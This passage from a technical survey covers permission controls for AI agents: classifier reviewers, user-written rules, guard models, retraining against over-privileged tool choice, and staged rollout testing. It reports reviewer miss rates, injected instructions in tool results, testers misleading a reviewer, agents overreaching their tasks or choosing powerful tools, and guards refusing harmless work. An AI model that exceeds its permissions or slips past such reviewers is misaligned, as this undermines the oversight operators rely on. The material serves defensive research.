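Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 and rejected 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The drop from 720 interruptions to three is consistent with OpenAI's statement that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often.

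Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project without review. A classifier checks most other actions, such as shell commands, using only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Its fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reasons about each one before blocking or allowing it.

| Test of the Claude Code classifier | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
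|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, in 52 real cases where the agent exceeded its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, in 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If errors were independent, a false-denial rate of 0.4% would affect about a third of tasks with 100 calls. The classifier returns its reason to the agent, which usually finds another way to proceed, so most false denials waste only one attempt. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the harness prompts the user. If no user is available, it ends the run.

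In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a set of proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests such reviewers for this error by keeping the operation identical and changing only the evidence of permission. The paper also warns that users may disable a reviewer that repeatedly blocks legitimate work.

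In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved and allowed only 6 that a tester had stopped. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test both companies' products with injected instructions. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks bypassed, so nearly all of this resistance came from the models themselves. The reviewer made a larger difference in Codex, where it reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

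Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. It has been the built-in starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI still warn against treating their reviewers as a security guarantee. OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and neither reviewer examines everything the agent does.

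### Rules written by users

Users could avoid repeated prompts by setting permissions in advance. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, including email, a trip to the airport and purchases. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them (overreach). For example, the agent tried to read the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

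One group approved or denied every action. A second group had an automatic reviewer, which ran eight actions without asking and passed ten to the participant. The third group first wrote rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each category, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approve each action | Automatic reviewer | Own rules |
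|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Participants who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point difference from the automatic reviewer was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The agent completed most of the necessary actions in all three groups.

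The rules failed mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left the decision for later. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", although a "never" rule would have blocked only overreach. They could not have known that when they wrote the rule, so "ask" was a reasonable choice.

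Participants who set their own rules saw fewer prompts than those asked to approve every action, yet they approved more of the overreach. Fewer prompts therefore don't necessarily make people more critical. The approval rates are not fully comparable, because participants who chose "never" did not see prompts they would probably have refused. Those missing prompts cannot explain the whole difference, since 60% of all overreach actions in this group ran, even counting those the rules decided automatically.

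The automatic reviewer in this experiment identified all seven overreach actions as doubtful and referred them to the participants, who still approved almost half.

Yan defines overreach as going beyond the assigned task, but users may welcome actions they did not request. For example, almost everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The simulation had no real consequences, and Yan recruited some participants in the rule-writing group later than the others, though the results were similar when these participants were excluded. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so user satisfaction is a poor measure of protection.

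### Rules from administrators, tasks and logs

The rules can also come from an administrator, a model or a record of past behaviour, and each source tends to produce a different kind of error.

| Source | Advantage | Typical error | Example on the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Knows the organisation's rules | Permissions too broad for most tasks | The agent can issue refunds while answering a delivery question |
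| Model, from the task | Permissions fit each task | Misunderstanding a vague or manipulated request | "Sort out my order" leads to permission for a refund |
| Past logs | Little writing | Unnecessary access becomes permanent | The policy permits `run_sql` because the agent often used it |

**Administrators** are the natural choice to write the refund agent's policy, because the customer who talks to the agent should not decide what it may do. Michael and Roesner warn that a customer could otherwise use such an agent to act maliciously. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a personal assistant often has no administrator, only a user who may know little about security.

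Companies have traditionally assigned permissions by role because nobody could adjust an employee's access for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is possible for agents, since software can read each task and calculate the permissions when assigning it. The administrator's rules can still set the maximum permissions.

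**A model can narrow an agent's permissions by deriving rules from the task**, as Progent's policy model does. In an example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), a coding assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise one project's open issues, then needs permission to write code for its next task, repairing a failed build. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that an ambiguous task may have no clear boundary and that a manipulated prompt may request more access than the user intended.

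A model can also misjudge which tools a plain-language rule covers. In a separate test, Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 sort tools into categories such as "delete" and "spend", using only their names, descriptions and arguments. The model's action labels fully matched the human labels for 69% of the 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions. In a simulation of "never" rules on the full set of 120 tools, 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked got through. Somebody therefore needs to check which tools a plain-language rule covers before anyone relies on it.

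Learning permission rules from past logs looks attractive for a retrofit because a deployed agent already has logs to learn from. *AgentGuardian* (2026) presents a system that uses an agent's execution logs to learn patterns of normal arguments, limits on the amount of text processed and the usual order of steps. It then turns these into an access policy for each tool.

This method can grant too many permissions, because an over-privileged agent's logs record the permissions it used, even if it could have done the task with fewer. Suppose the refund agent ran 400 database queries last month, and 380 of them looked up a single order. `read_order` could have supplied the same information for those 380, but a policy based on the log would still permit `run_sql`. In the notation used earlier, the log shows the permissions $A(\rho)$ of the plan that the agent chose. A different plan $\rho'$ might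 have reached the same goal with fewer permissions, $A(\rho') \subset A(\rho)$, but it does not appear in the log because the agent never ran it.

This is a realistic problem because, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, agents often choose a more powerful tool than they need. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) describes a similar problem in systems for human users, where the permissions that people use drift away from an organisation's security aims. Logs that cover too short a period can also make a policy too strict, as with the agent's network connections.

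Rerunning tasks without a permission gives better evidence of whether they need it. *Aletheia* (2026) tests coding agents this way and checks the resulting program instead of accepting the agent's claim to have finished. If the task still succeeds, it did not need the permission. A failure is less conclusive, because the model may have failed for another reason. For the refund agent, the shop could use the log to find permissions that might be unnecessary, withdraw `run_sql` in a test copy and repeat the 380 lookups there. Observe-only mode can then show which real requests the new policy would block.

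### Where approval is worth the interruption

The main argument for human approval is that some actions can't be undone. An automatic reviewer that misses 17% of an agent's overreaching actions is weak protection for a production database, and a fixed rule may not cover an unusual case. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems. In Yan's experiment, people who judged every action blocked more overreach than either of the other groups.

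Critics of frequent approval reply that it offers little protection in practice. Trębacz and colleagues argue that constant requests make security worse, because users stop reading them or switch to full access. Anthropic's test supports the concern about attention, but both companies sell the automatic alternative and so have an interest in the result.

The two positions are compatible if the operator requires approval only for a few consequential decisions. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with a plan for the whole task than with a single command, although plans may also give them more to disagree with. For the refund agent, the shop could let small refunds run under fixed rules and ask an employee only about larger ones. It should keep the refund cap in the payment system, so that a careless approval cannot refund more than the price of the order.

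The shop can also measure its employees' attention, as Anthropic did with its testers. It could occasionally insert a fake refund request that breaks a clear rule, with the payment disabled. If employees approve most of these requests, the shop should reduce the number of prompts or replace the approval step with a fixed rule where it can.

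## Changing the model to work under new controls

Controls outside the model stop forbidden actions, but they don't help the model find a permitted way to finish the task. An organisation can also change how the model behaves, so that it proposes fewer forbidden calls and recovers better when one is blocked. The table lists the options from cheapest to most expensive.

| Option | What the organisation does | Access to the weights | Main cost |
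|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Adds rules to the prompt | Not needed | A longer prompt |
| Examples | Adds worked cases of good behaviour after a refusal | Not needed | Writing the cases and keeping them current |
| Guard model | Runs a second model that comments on each planned action | Not needed | A second model and a delay at every step |
| Post-training | Trains the agent's own model further | Needed, unless the provider sells fine-tuning | Training data, hardware and new tests |

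A developer who rents a model can use the first three, but a customer of a hosted product may be able to change only the instructions.

### Security instructions in the prompt

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents choose a more powerful tool than a task needs, and whether instructions make this less common. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios in eight areas, including databases, healthcare and education. Each scenario has one user request and six tools, three with low privileges and three with high. Any of the six can complete the task alone. Two language models checked that this was true of every tool, and human reviewers then discarded doubtful scenarios.

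In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent can submit the enrolment through the student's adviser, or use an administrator's tool that bypasses all the checks. Each low-privilege tool returns a temporary error on its first call and works on the next, while the high-privilege tools work immediately. The agent has five turns.

Let $p(t)$ be the privilege level of tool $t$, and $U$ the set of adequate tools that the agent has not yet ruled out. Choosing tool $t_h$ is over-privileged if

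$$\text{some } t_\ell \in U \text{ satisfies } p(t_\ell) < p(t_h)$$

The benchmark counts a low-privilege tool as ruled out once the agent has tried it, so an agent may use a high-privilege tool without penalty after trying all three low-privilege ones. The main measure is the share of scenarios in which the agent makes an over-privileged choice.

Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying a single low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. In the refund agent, a brief failure of `read_order` might lead the model to use `run_sql`.

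The researchers then added a security principle to the prompt, instructing the agent to prefer tools with the minimum permissions, avoid elevated permissions unless strictly necessary, and retry or try another tool at the same level before escalating. This reduced over-privileged choices in three Qwen3 models, but the effect weakened once low-privilege tools had failed, even though the instruction explicitly covered that case.

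A shop can write a more specific rule, such as "if `read_order` fails twice, tell the customer that the order system is unavailable". Its harness can also retry calls that fail with temporary errors, so the model doesn't see the first failure. Yang and colleagues tested neither remedy, but both address the situation where they found most of GPT-5.2's over-privileged choices.

### Examples of what to do after a refusal

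An example can show the model a whole sequence of steps. For instance, a customer asks for a £620 refund, the harness refuses the call, and the agent offers to pass the case to an employee without trying a smaller amount. A second example could show a temporary error, where retrying is correct, so that the model learns to distinguish refusals from temporary errors.

The evidence that examples in the prompt help an agent work under new controls is indirect. Yang and colleagues used worked examples only as training data. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) tested examples on a guard, a separate model that decides whether to allow a request or action. One method it compared, Synapse, shows the guard similar past cases with the correct decisions. Synapse raised the guard's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.818 to 0.891. An agent may benefit less, because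 finding another way to complete a task is harder than deciding whether to allow an action.

Examples also need updating. If the shop raises its refund limit or renames a tool, an old example will teach the model the wrong limit or a tool call that no longer works.

### A guard that returns its reasons

A guard can help an agent more if it explains what is wrong with a plan. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, present TRIAD, which works as follows:

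1. The agent states its plan and proposes a tool call.
2. Before the call runs, the guard reads the user's task, the history, the plan, the call and the list of tools. It writes a short analysis and decides "proceed", "update" or "refuse".
3. After "proceed", the harness runs the call. After "refuse", the agent tells the user that it cannot comply, and the task ends.
4. After "update", the harness gives the analysis to the agent, which makes a new plan for the guard to check. If three attempts don't lead to "proceed", the run ends without the call.

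The "update" decision is for legitimate tasks that contain a harmful part. Suppose a tool result in the kettle case contains an injected instruction to email another customer's order to a stranger. A guard that can only allow or block might stop the whole case, while TRIAD's guard can have the agent ignore the instruction and continue with the refund.

TRIAD's guard is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers collected 5,288 agent runs and had GPT-5.4 write an analysis and a decision for each, discarding any whose decision contradicted the known correct one. TRIAD needs only the agent's visible plans and calls, so it also works with closed models.

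Sun and colleagues tested TRIAD on ASB, pairing 51 ordinary tasks with 40 attack goals. The figures in the table are for injections in tool results, averaged over two ways of wording the injections.

| Agent's model | Attack success, no guard | Attack success, TRIAD | Task success, no guard | Task success, TRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99.5% | 6.1% | 1.6% | 61.6% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 60.2% | 7.7% | 57.7% | 75.1% |
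| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 88.7% | 6.1% | 36.4% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.4% | 11.4% | 70.4% | 72.8% |

Task success rose because the injections had also been preventing the agents from finishing their work. Both the loop and the guard's training mattered. When the same Qwen model was used as the guard without fine-tuning, average attack success was slightly lower (5.4%, versus 7.8% with the fine-tuned guard), but average task success was only 26.5%, versus 72.7%. The guard without fine-tuning usually refused when it should have asked for a new plan.

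The trained guard still blocks legitimate work. On the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests, the refusal rate was 0% to 4% without a guard and 12.5% to 19.3% with TRIAD, depending on the agent's model. But on the ASB tasks without attacks, the agent performed almost as well with TRIAD as without it. An organisation therefore has to measure false refusals on its own tasks.

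TRIAD also slows the agent down. With Qwen3-32B, the average time per step rose from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds, which would add about 100 seconds to a 20-step task. The longest step took 27.54 seconds. Long revision loops were rare, since 93% of "update" decisions needed only one further revision and 2.5% reached the limit.

The guard is a language model that reads untrusted text, so it cannot guarantee protection. Sun and colleagues tested it only with fixed attack wordings, not with attacks written to deceive the guard. In the refund agent, a guard like this could help the model replan, while the call check and the payment system's cap would still enforce the limits.

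### Updating a guard from user reports

A shop's first guard will probably make mistakes because nobody has written down every local rule. LiSA uses the mistakes that users report to correct a guard without retraining it. Periodically, a larger model turns new reports into general rules, such as "sharing public information is appropriate even for professionals in confidential roles". When similar cases have different correct answers, LiSA also writes narrower rules for them. For each new case, it adds up to two general and two narrow rules to the guard's prompt.

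A single mistaken report could produce a bad general rule, so LiSA waits for evidence. If $s$ cases support a rule and $c$ contradict it, its confidence score is the 5% quantile of a beta distribution:

$$\text{Conf} = Q_{0.05}\big(\text{Beta}(1+s,\,1+c)\big)$$

LiSA scores a general rule with a cautious estimate of how often the rule is right, and uses the rule only if the score is at least 0.55. If no cases contradict the rule, the score is $0.05^{1/(1+s)}$, where $s$ is the number of supporting cases. This gives 0.22 after one supporting case, 0.549 after four and 0.61 after five. Such a rule therefore needs five supporting cases before LiSA uses it, although its observed accuracy is 100% from the first.

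Kim, Miculicich and colleagues simulated 5 to 10 days of use on three benchmarks, two on privacy and one on harmful requests, with 50 or 60 cases a day. The next table shows the average F1 score at the end, with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite as the guard. For the last two columns, they reversed some of the reported labels.

| Method | Correct reports | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed guard | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
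| Similar past cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| General rules only (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Most of LiSA's advantage when reports are correct comes from the narrow rules, since it scored 0.931 without them. The confidence threshold matters more when reports are unreliable. With 20% of labels reversed, LiSA scored only 0.854 without the threshold.

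LiSA writes its rules outside the request path, so the only delay it adds for users comes from the search and the longer prompt. The researchers found that a small guard with LiSA balanced speed and accuracy better than larger guards that did not adapt.

In the simulation, the guard received a report for every mistake. Real reports would be fewer and less balanced. A customer whose refund the guard wrongly blocks will complain, but one who receives an undeserved refund probably won't, so the rules could gradually become too permissive. Dishonest customers could also coordinate false reports, which are harder to handle than random errors. The shop could reduce both risks by accepting reports only from employees and having them check a sample of approved refunds.

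*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the agent's model fixed but updates its safety instructions, memory, skills and permission policy after every task, and retrains the guard at longer intervals. Of 1,024 test tasks, 14.0% had an unsafe outcome and 76.1% succeeded, compared with 28.4% and 43.8% for the same system without updates. Most of the gain came without retraining the guard. The system learned from the benchmark's evaluation of every task, which a business using the agent would not have.

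A mistaken automatic update to a permission policy could remove a firm limit, a risk that updating a guard's advice doesn't carry. An organization that updates policies automatically could apply Progent's rule that any expansion of permissions needs approval.

### Further training of the agent's own model

Yang and colleagues also trained models to prefer low-privilege tools. The training had two stages and used scenarios that did not overlap with the benchmark. In the first stage, they fine-tuned the models on 1,994 worked examples generated by a much larger Qwen model. These examples compare the tools' permissions and distinguish temporary errors from real limitations.

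The second stage was reinforcement learning on 1,199 other requests, with eight attempts at each. It used GRPO, one of the algorithms in the ALFWorld experiments. Apart from small adjustments for length and efficiency, the reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if low-privilege tools alone complete the task} \\ 0.3 & \text{if not, but the agent tries all of them before escalating} \\ -1 & \text{if the agent escalates earlier} \\ 0.1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

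The first stage was necessary, because when the researchers skipped it and applied reinforcement learning directly to one of the models, rewards fell to almost zero. The second stage, reinforcement learning, ran on one machine with eight A100 graphics processors, which many companies can afford, but it requires access to the model's weights. A customer of a closed model could repeat this stage only if the provider sells reinforcement learning as a service.

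The table shows over-privileged choices after training, and scores before and after on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K) and tool selection (MetaTool).

| Model | Over-privileged choices after training | MMLU | GSM8K | MetaTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 39.71% | 78.02 → 77.44 | 95.23 → 93.25 | 79.38 → 76.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.02% | 81.55 → 81.27 | 95.95 → 95.00 | 79.37 → 79.50 |
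| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 18.93% | 80.30 → 79.63 | 95.83 → 95.22 | 67.51 → 65.75 |

For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. All three models improved more with training than with the security instructions. In one scenario, an article has the wrong publication time and the usual editing tool is temporarily unavailable. Before training, Qwen3-4B used an administrator's override. After training, it submitted a correction request, retried when the request timed out, and succeeded.

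The trained models' general abilities declined slightly in most tests. But these tests don't measure success on agent tasks, and the researchers don't report how many of the benchmark's tasks the models completed. A model that avoids powerful tools could still run out of turns before finishing a task.

The training also doesn't cover the permission refusals that a retrofit introduces. The researchers excluded errors such as "Permission denied", and every low-privilege tool worked on its second call, so the models learned to keep trying. That is usually the wrong response to a permission refusal. To train a model for new controls, an operator would need scenarios with those controls' actual refusals, including some where the correct response is to stop or ask a person.

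Training also doesn't fully prevent over-privileged choices. Qwen3-8B still made one in 147 of the 544 scenarios after training, so the shop should still remove `run_sql` if the agent doesn't need it. Training is useful when the agent needs both tools, because it reduces unnecessary use of the more powerful one.

Retraining can also have unintended effects on behaviour. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, an existing method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on harmful tasks from 21.6% to 85.8%, but over-privileged tool choices also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. With another model, Ministral-8B, over-privileged choices fell from 68.8% to 62.5%. After any retraining, an operator therefore has to retest tool choice and ordinary work as well as the behaviour the retraining targeted.

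### Training under several harnesses

Developers could also prepare a model for later changes by training it under several harnesses. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model trained under a single harness may rely on it to signal when to reflect or stop. Varying the harness makes the model learn skills that work in all of the harnesses used. KAT-Coder's training harnesses include Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands.

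*OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same tasks, one under the ZeroClaw harness alone and one under ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. The first copy's success rate rose slightly under the two harnesses it had not trained with, from 11.4% to 14.7% under OpenClaw and from 12.2% to 16.8% under Codex. The second copy reached 20.9% under OpenClaw and 32.5% under Codex, and it also did better than the first under ZeroClaw.

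The second copy had trained under all three test harnesses, so the larger gains don't show that training under varied harnesses prepares a model for an unfamiliar one. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more suitable test, in which a model trains under selected combinations of harness features and then works under unseen combinations and outside harnesses.

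The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using both approaches. The developers fine-tuned their coding models on 1.3 billion tokens of runs from several outside harnesses, which they say improved generalisation in internal tests. They then ran reinforcement learning in the harness their customers use. A developer that controls both the model and the harness can include a new restriction in the next round of training. An operator that can't do this may have to rely on shorter retraining, which closed only part of the gap in the ALFWorld experiments by Kim and colleagues.

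For permission controls, the training examples should probably include missing tools, refused calls and calls that wait for approval. A model might then learn to check which tools it has and to treat a refusal as a normal result, but these studies did not test that.

### When the vendor replaces the model

The provider of a hosted model may update or withdraw it after an organisation has tuned its controls. The permissions stay the same, but the new model may respond differently to the instructions, examples and guard feedback. The results above suggest that the differences could be large. With the same tools and prompt, some models made over-privileged choices less than 10% of the time, while one did so 64.9% of the time. With TRIAD's guard, attacks through tool results succeeded almost twice as often against GPT-5.1 as against Qwen3-32B.

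A new model can also be incompatible with a control. Sun and colleagues could not properly test ToolSafe, an earlier guard system, with GPT-5.1. ToolSafe requires the agent to write tool calls as plain text with fixed markers, while GPT-5.1 tends to use its built-in format. The model often returned a final answer or arguments without a tool name, so most of its calls never ran.

Cheng and colleagues repeated their experiment with another model, Qwen3.7-Flash, and also found large improvements. Because they ran the adaptation again with the new model, the result shows that an operator can repeat the tuning but doesn't show whether the old tuning carries over.

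If the provider offers fixed model versions, the shop can keep using the old version while it tests the new one. Otherwise, it may first notice the change when its logs show more refusals, more malformed calls or more use of powerful tools. The shop should keep its instructions and examples separate from the rules that enforce its limits, so that it can adjust the instructions and examples for a new model without touching the refund cap or the agent's credentials.

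## Testing and introducing a control on a running system

On its first day, a new control can block work that customers are waiting for or leave open the access it should close. Benchmark results cannot rule out either problem for a particular business, because scores depend on the harness, the tools and the tasks. An organisation therefore has to test the control on its own agent, usually while the agent is in use.

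Access control in other software offers a detailed precedent. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google moved employees' computers from an internal network that gave direct access to servers to one where a gateway checks every request. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's gateway for requests to language models, which serves more than 12,000 developers. It controls spending and access to models, and PayPal is still extending it to agents' tool calls. Both companies report on their own projects and neither compared its procedure with another, so the accounts show that these steps can work but don't establish that they are the best ones.

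For the refund agent, the procedure could look like this:

| Step | What the shop does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List | Lists the agent's tools, credentials and memories | A control on one route fails if another route has the same effect |
| 2. Record | Logs real calls and their results | The rules have to fit the work the agent really does |
| 3. Observe | Runs the new rules without blocking anything | Staff find false denials before customers do |
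| 4. Replay | Repeats past tasks in a test copy with the rules switched on | The log cannot show what the agent does after a refusal |
| 5. Enforce for a few | Applies the rules to a small share of customers | Mistakes affect few people |
| 6. Widen | Adds more customers and lets exceptions expire | Rare tasks appear only at a larger scale |
| 7. Keep a way back | Prepares a fallback without the old access | A faulty control may need to be withdrawn quickly |

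Operators should remove access that is already causing harm before going through these steps. For example, if attackers are using `run_sql` to read other customers' orders, the shop should withdraw the tool immediately and test afterwards, because observe-only mode would let every attack through.

### Listing and recording

The refund agent has four tools, but a large company may have far more to list. According to *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026), PayPal's internal tool proxy covers more than 100 tool servers and 2,000 tools. For each tool, the list should include the credential it uses, the other programs that share this credential, and any other way to produce the same effect.

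Microsoft found several gaps of this kind during a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. The agent could still perform a blocked action through another channel. A tool server expanded what it offered after Microsoft connected it, and the Model Context Protocol provided no way to detect the change. The agent also found a customer's secret in a code repository and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it. The list therefore has to cover the contents of the agent's memory, and software should regularly compare the tools with their approved descriptions.

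Each log entry needs to record who did what, the call's result, and the versions of the model and harness. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) also recommends recording which version of the policy was active at each step. Without these details, later tests may be impossible. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) scores whether a decision could be replayed from its records, and treats missing evidence as a finding.

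The log should come from a component that every request passes through. PayPal first kept usage records in a queue in the gateway's memory and silently lost some whenever the queue was full or the program shut down. It then moved them to the access log of its proxy, which also records interrupted and rejected requests.

### Observe-only mode

In observe-only mode, a control records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. Google began with a new policy server that reproduced the existing network assignments, and switched it on once its decisions rarely differed from the old ones. Google then installed a simulator on employees' computers that logged all traffic the new network would block. Each log entry identified the user and the service, so engineers knew which programs to repair before moving that user to the new network.

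On the refund agent, the harness would log "would refuse" for a £620 refund but still allow it. An employee then decides whether each logged refusal would have been correct. Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that the control is accurate. If the employee finds no false denials in 300 independent tasks, the true false-denial rate could still be as high as about 1%, because the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly $3/n$ when no errors occur in $n$ tasks.

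The shop should decide in advance which results would justify enforcement. Wu (2026) did this in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* for a program that checks an agent's reports for plausible but false content. The first observe-only run revealed a systematic false alarm, which Wu fixed, and the following 26 days passed without another. The program then ran in enforcing mode for 12 days and raised no alarms, so Wu reported its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, as undefined for that period. This was one checker in one system, and it did not control permissions, but the precision of a refund rule that never fires is undefined for the same reason.

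During development, Wu also found that the enforcing mode had no effect and produced no error. After switching on a rule, the shop should send a forbidden test call and confirm that the tool refuses it.

An observe-only log is reliable only up to the first action in each task that the control would have refused. For example, if the harness logs a refusal but still makes a £620 payment, the agent then emails a confirmation that it would not have sent if the control had been enforced. Counting every later entry as a separate problem would exaggerate or hide the control's effect.

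### Estimating the loss of task success

The overall success rate after a control starts depends on the tasks it blocks and on the tasks it merely disturbs. A simple estimate is

$$S = (1-b)(p-d) + b\,r$$

Here $p$ is the success rate before the control, $b$ the share of tasks whose usual path the control blocks, $r$ the success rate on those tasks afterwards, and $d$ the loss on the rest. The formula assumes that both groups of tasks had the same success rate before the control.

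As an illustration with invented numbers, let $p = 0.80$, $b = 0.15$, $d = 0.02$ and $r = 0.50$:

$$S = 0.85 \times 0.78 + 0.15 \times 0.50 = 0.738$$

The success rate falls by 6.2 percentage points. Blocked tasks account for 4.5 points and the small disturbance to all other tasks for 1.7. If clearer refusals or a new, narrower tool raised $r$ to 0.70, the total loss would shrink to 3.2 points. This shop would therefore gain more by helping the agent after a refusal than by removing the disturbance entirely.

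Observe-only mode gives an estimate of $b$, the share of tasks with at least one action the control would have refused. It cannot provide $r$, because the agent never receives the refusal. It also cannot provide the part of $d$ that comes from changed tool names or instructions, unless those changes are already active. Measuring both requires running the agent under the new control.

### How many tasks a test needs

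Suppose the shop wants to detect a fall from 80% to 75%. It assigns tasks at random to the old or the new setting, accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Each group then needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.80\times0.20 + 0.75\times0.25\big)}{(0.80-0.75)^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

tasks. A test with 100 tasks per group would usually miss a fall of this size.

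Running the same tasks under both settings can need fewer, because an easy task succeeds twice and a hopeless one fails twice, and neither adds noise to the comparison. Only tasks whose outcome changes matter. If $\psi$ is the share of tasks that change in either direction and $\delta$ the difference in success rates, the number of tasks is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\psi-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

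If 10% of tasks fail only under the new control and 5% fail only without it, then $\psi = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and about 460 tasks are enough. Running each task with and without the control takes 920 runs, compared with 2,180 for two separate groups. If the two outcomes for each task are unrelated, this advantage disappears, because $\psi$ is 0.35 and the formula gives 1,090 tasks, or 2,180 runs.

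Agents vary from run to run, so some outcomes will change even if the control has no effect. Repeating each task reduces this noise, but ten runs of one task are not ten independent tasks. When comparing harnesses in *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) account for this by resampling whole tasks, with all their runs, to calculate confidence intervals.

### Replaying past tasks

The quickest form of replay passes recorded calls through the new rules without running the agent. PayPal can test a draft spending rule against current usage this way. The replay shows which calls the rules would refuse, and checking thousands of calls takes little time.

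This kind of replay becomes misleading once the agent would depart from the recorded run. After a refused £620 refund, the agent might pass the case to an employee, try £499 or give up. The later recorded results come from a run in which the refund went through, so they cannot show which of these the agent would do.

The agent therefore has to continue live from the point of the refusal. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for finding the causes of agent failures, shows how to do this:

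1. Start from the task's original state and repeat the recorded actions up to the chosen step.
2. Confirm that every result matches the record exactly.
3. Replace the next action and let the same agent continue on its own.
4. Repeat the procedure with the original action as a placebo, and compare the outcomes.

To test a control, the shop would return a refusal in one version and run the original call in the other. The second version is the placebo, which is needed because a fresh continuation may end differently even when nothing has changed.

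ReplayRCA needs an environment that behaves identically every time. A test copy with a frozen database and a simulated payment service comes close, unlike a supplier's live delivery service. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) notes that one published method reruns agents from a recorded state with no explanation of how it restores that state and no measurement of how accurate its replays are. The shop should first replay some tasks unchanged and count how often the restored state matches the original.

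In a replay of an old conversation, the customer's side is harder to reproduce than the database. If the agent now asks for a photo of the customer's kettle, for example, the old conversation contains no answer. An employee or another model has to play the customer, and may be more cooperative than a real one. The test copy of the system also has to be separate from the live tools, or the replay will pay old refunds again.

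### What to measure besides success

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Forbidden actions still possible | Scripts attempt each forbidden action by every known route |
| False denials | Employees review a sample of refusals |
| Delay | Time from request to finished task, including waits for approval |
| Cost | Spending on all attempts, including failures, per completed task |
| Work handed back | Cases and minutes that return to employees |

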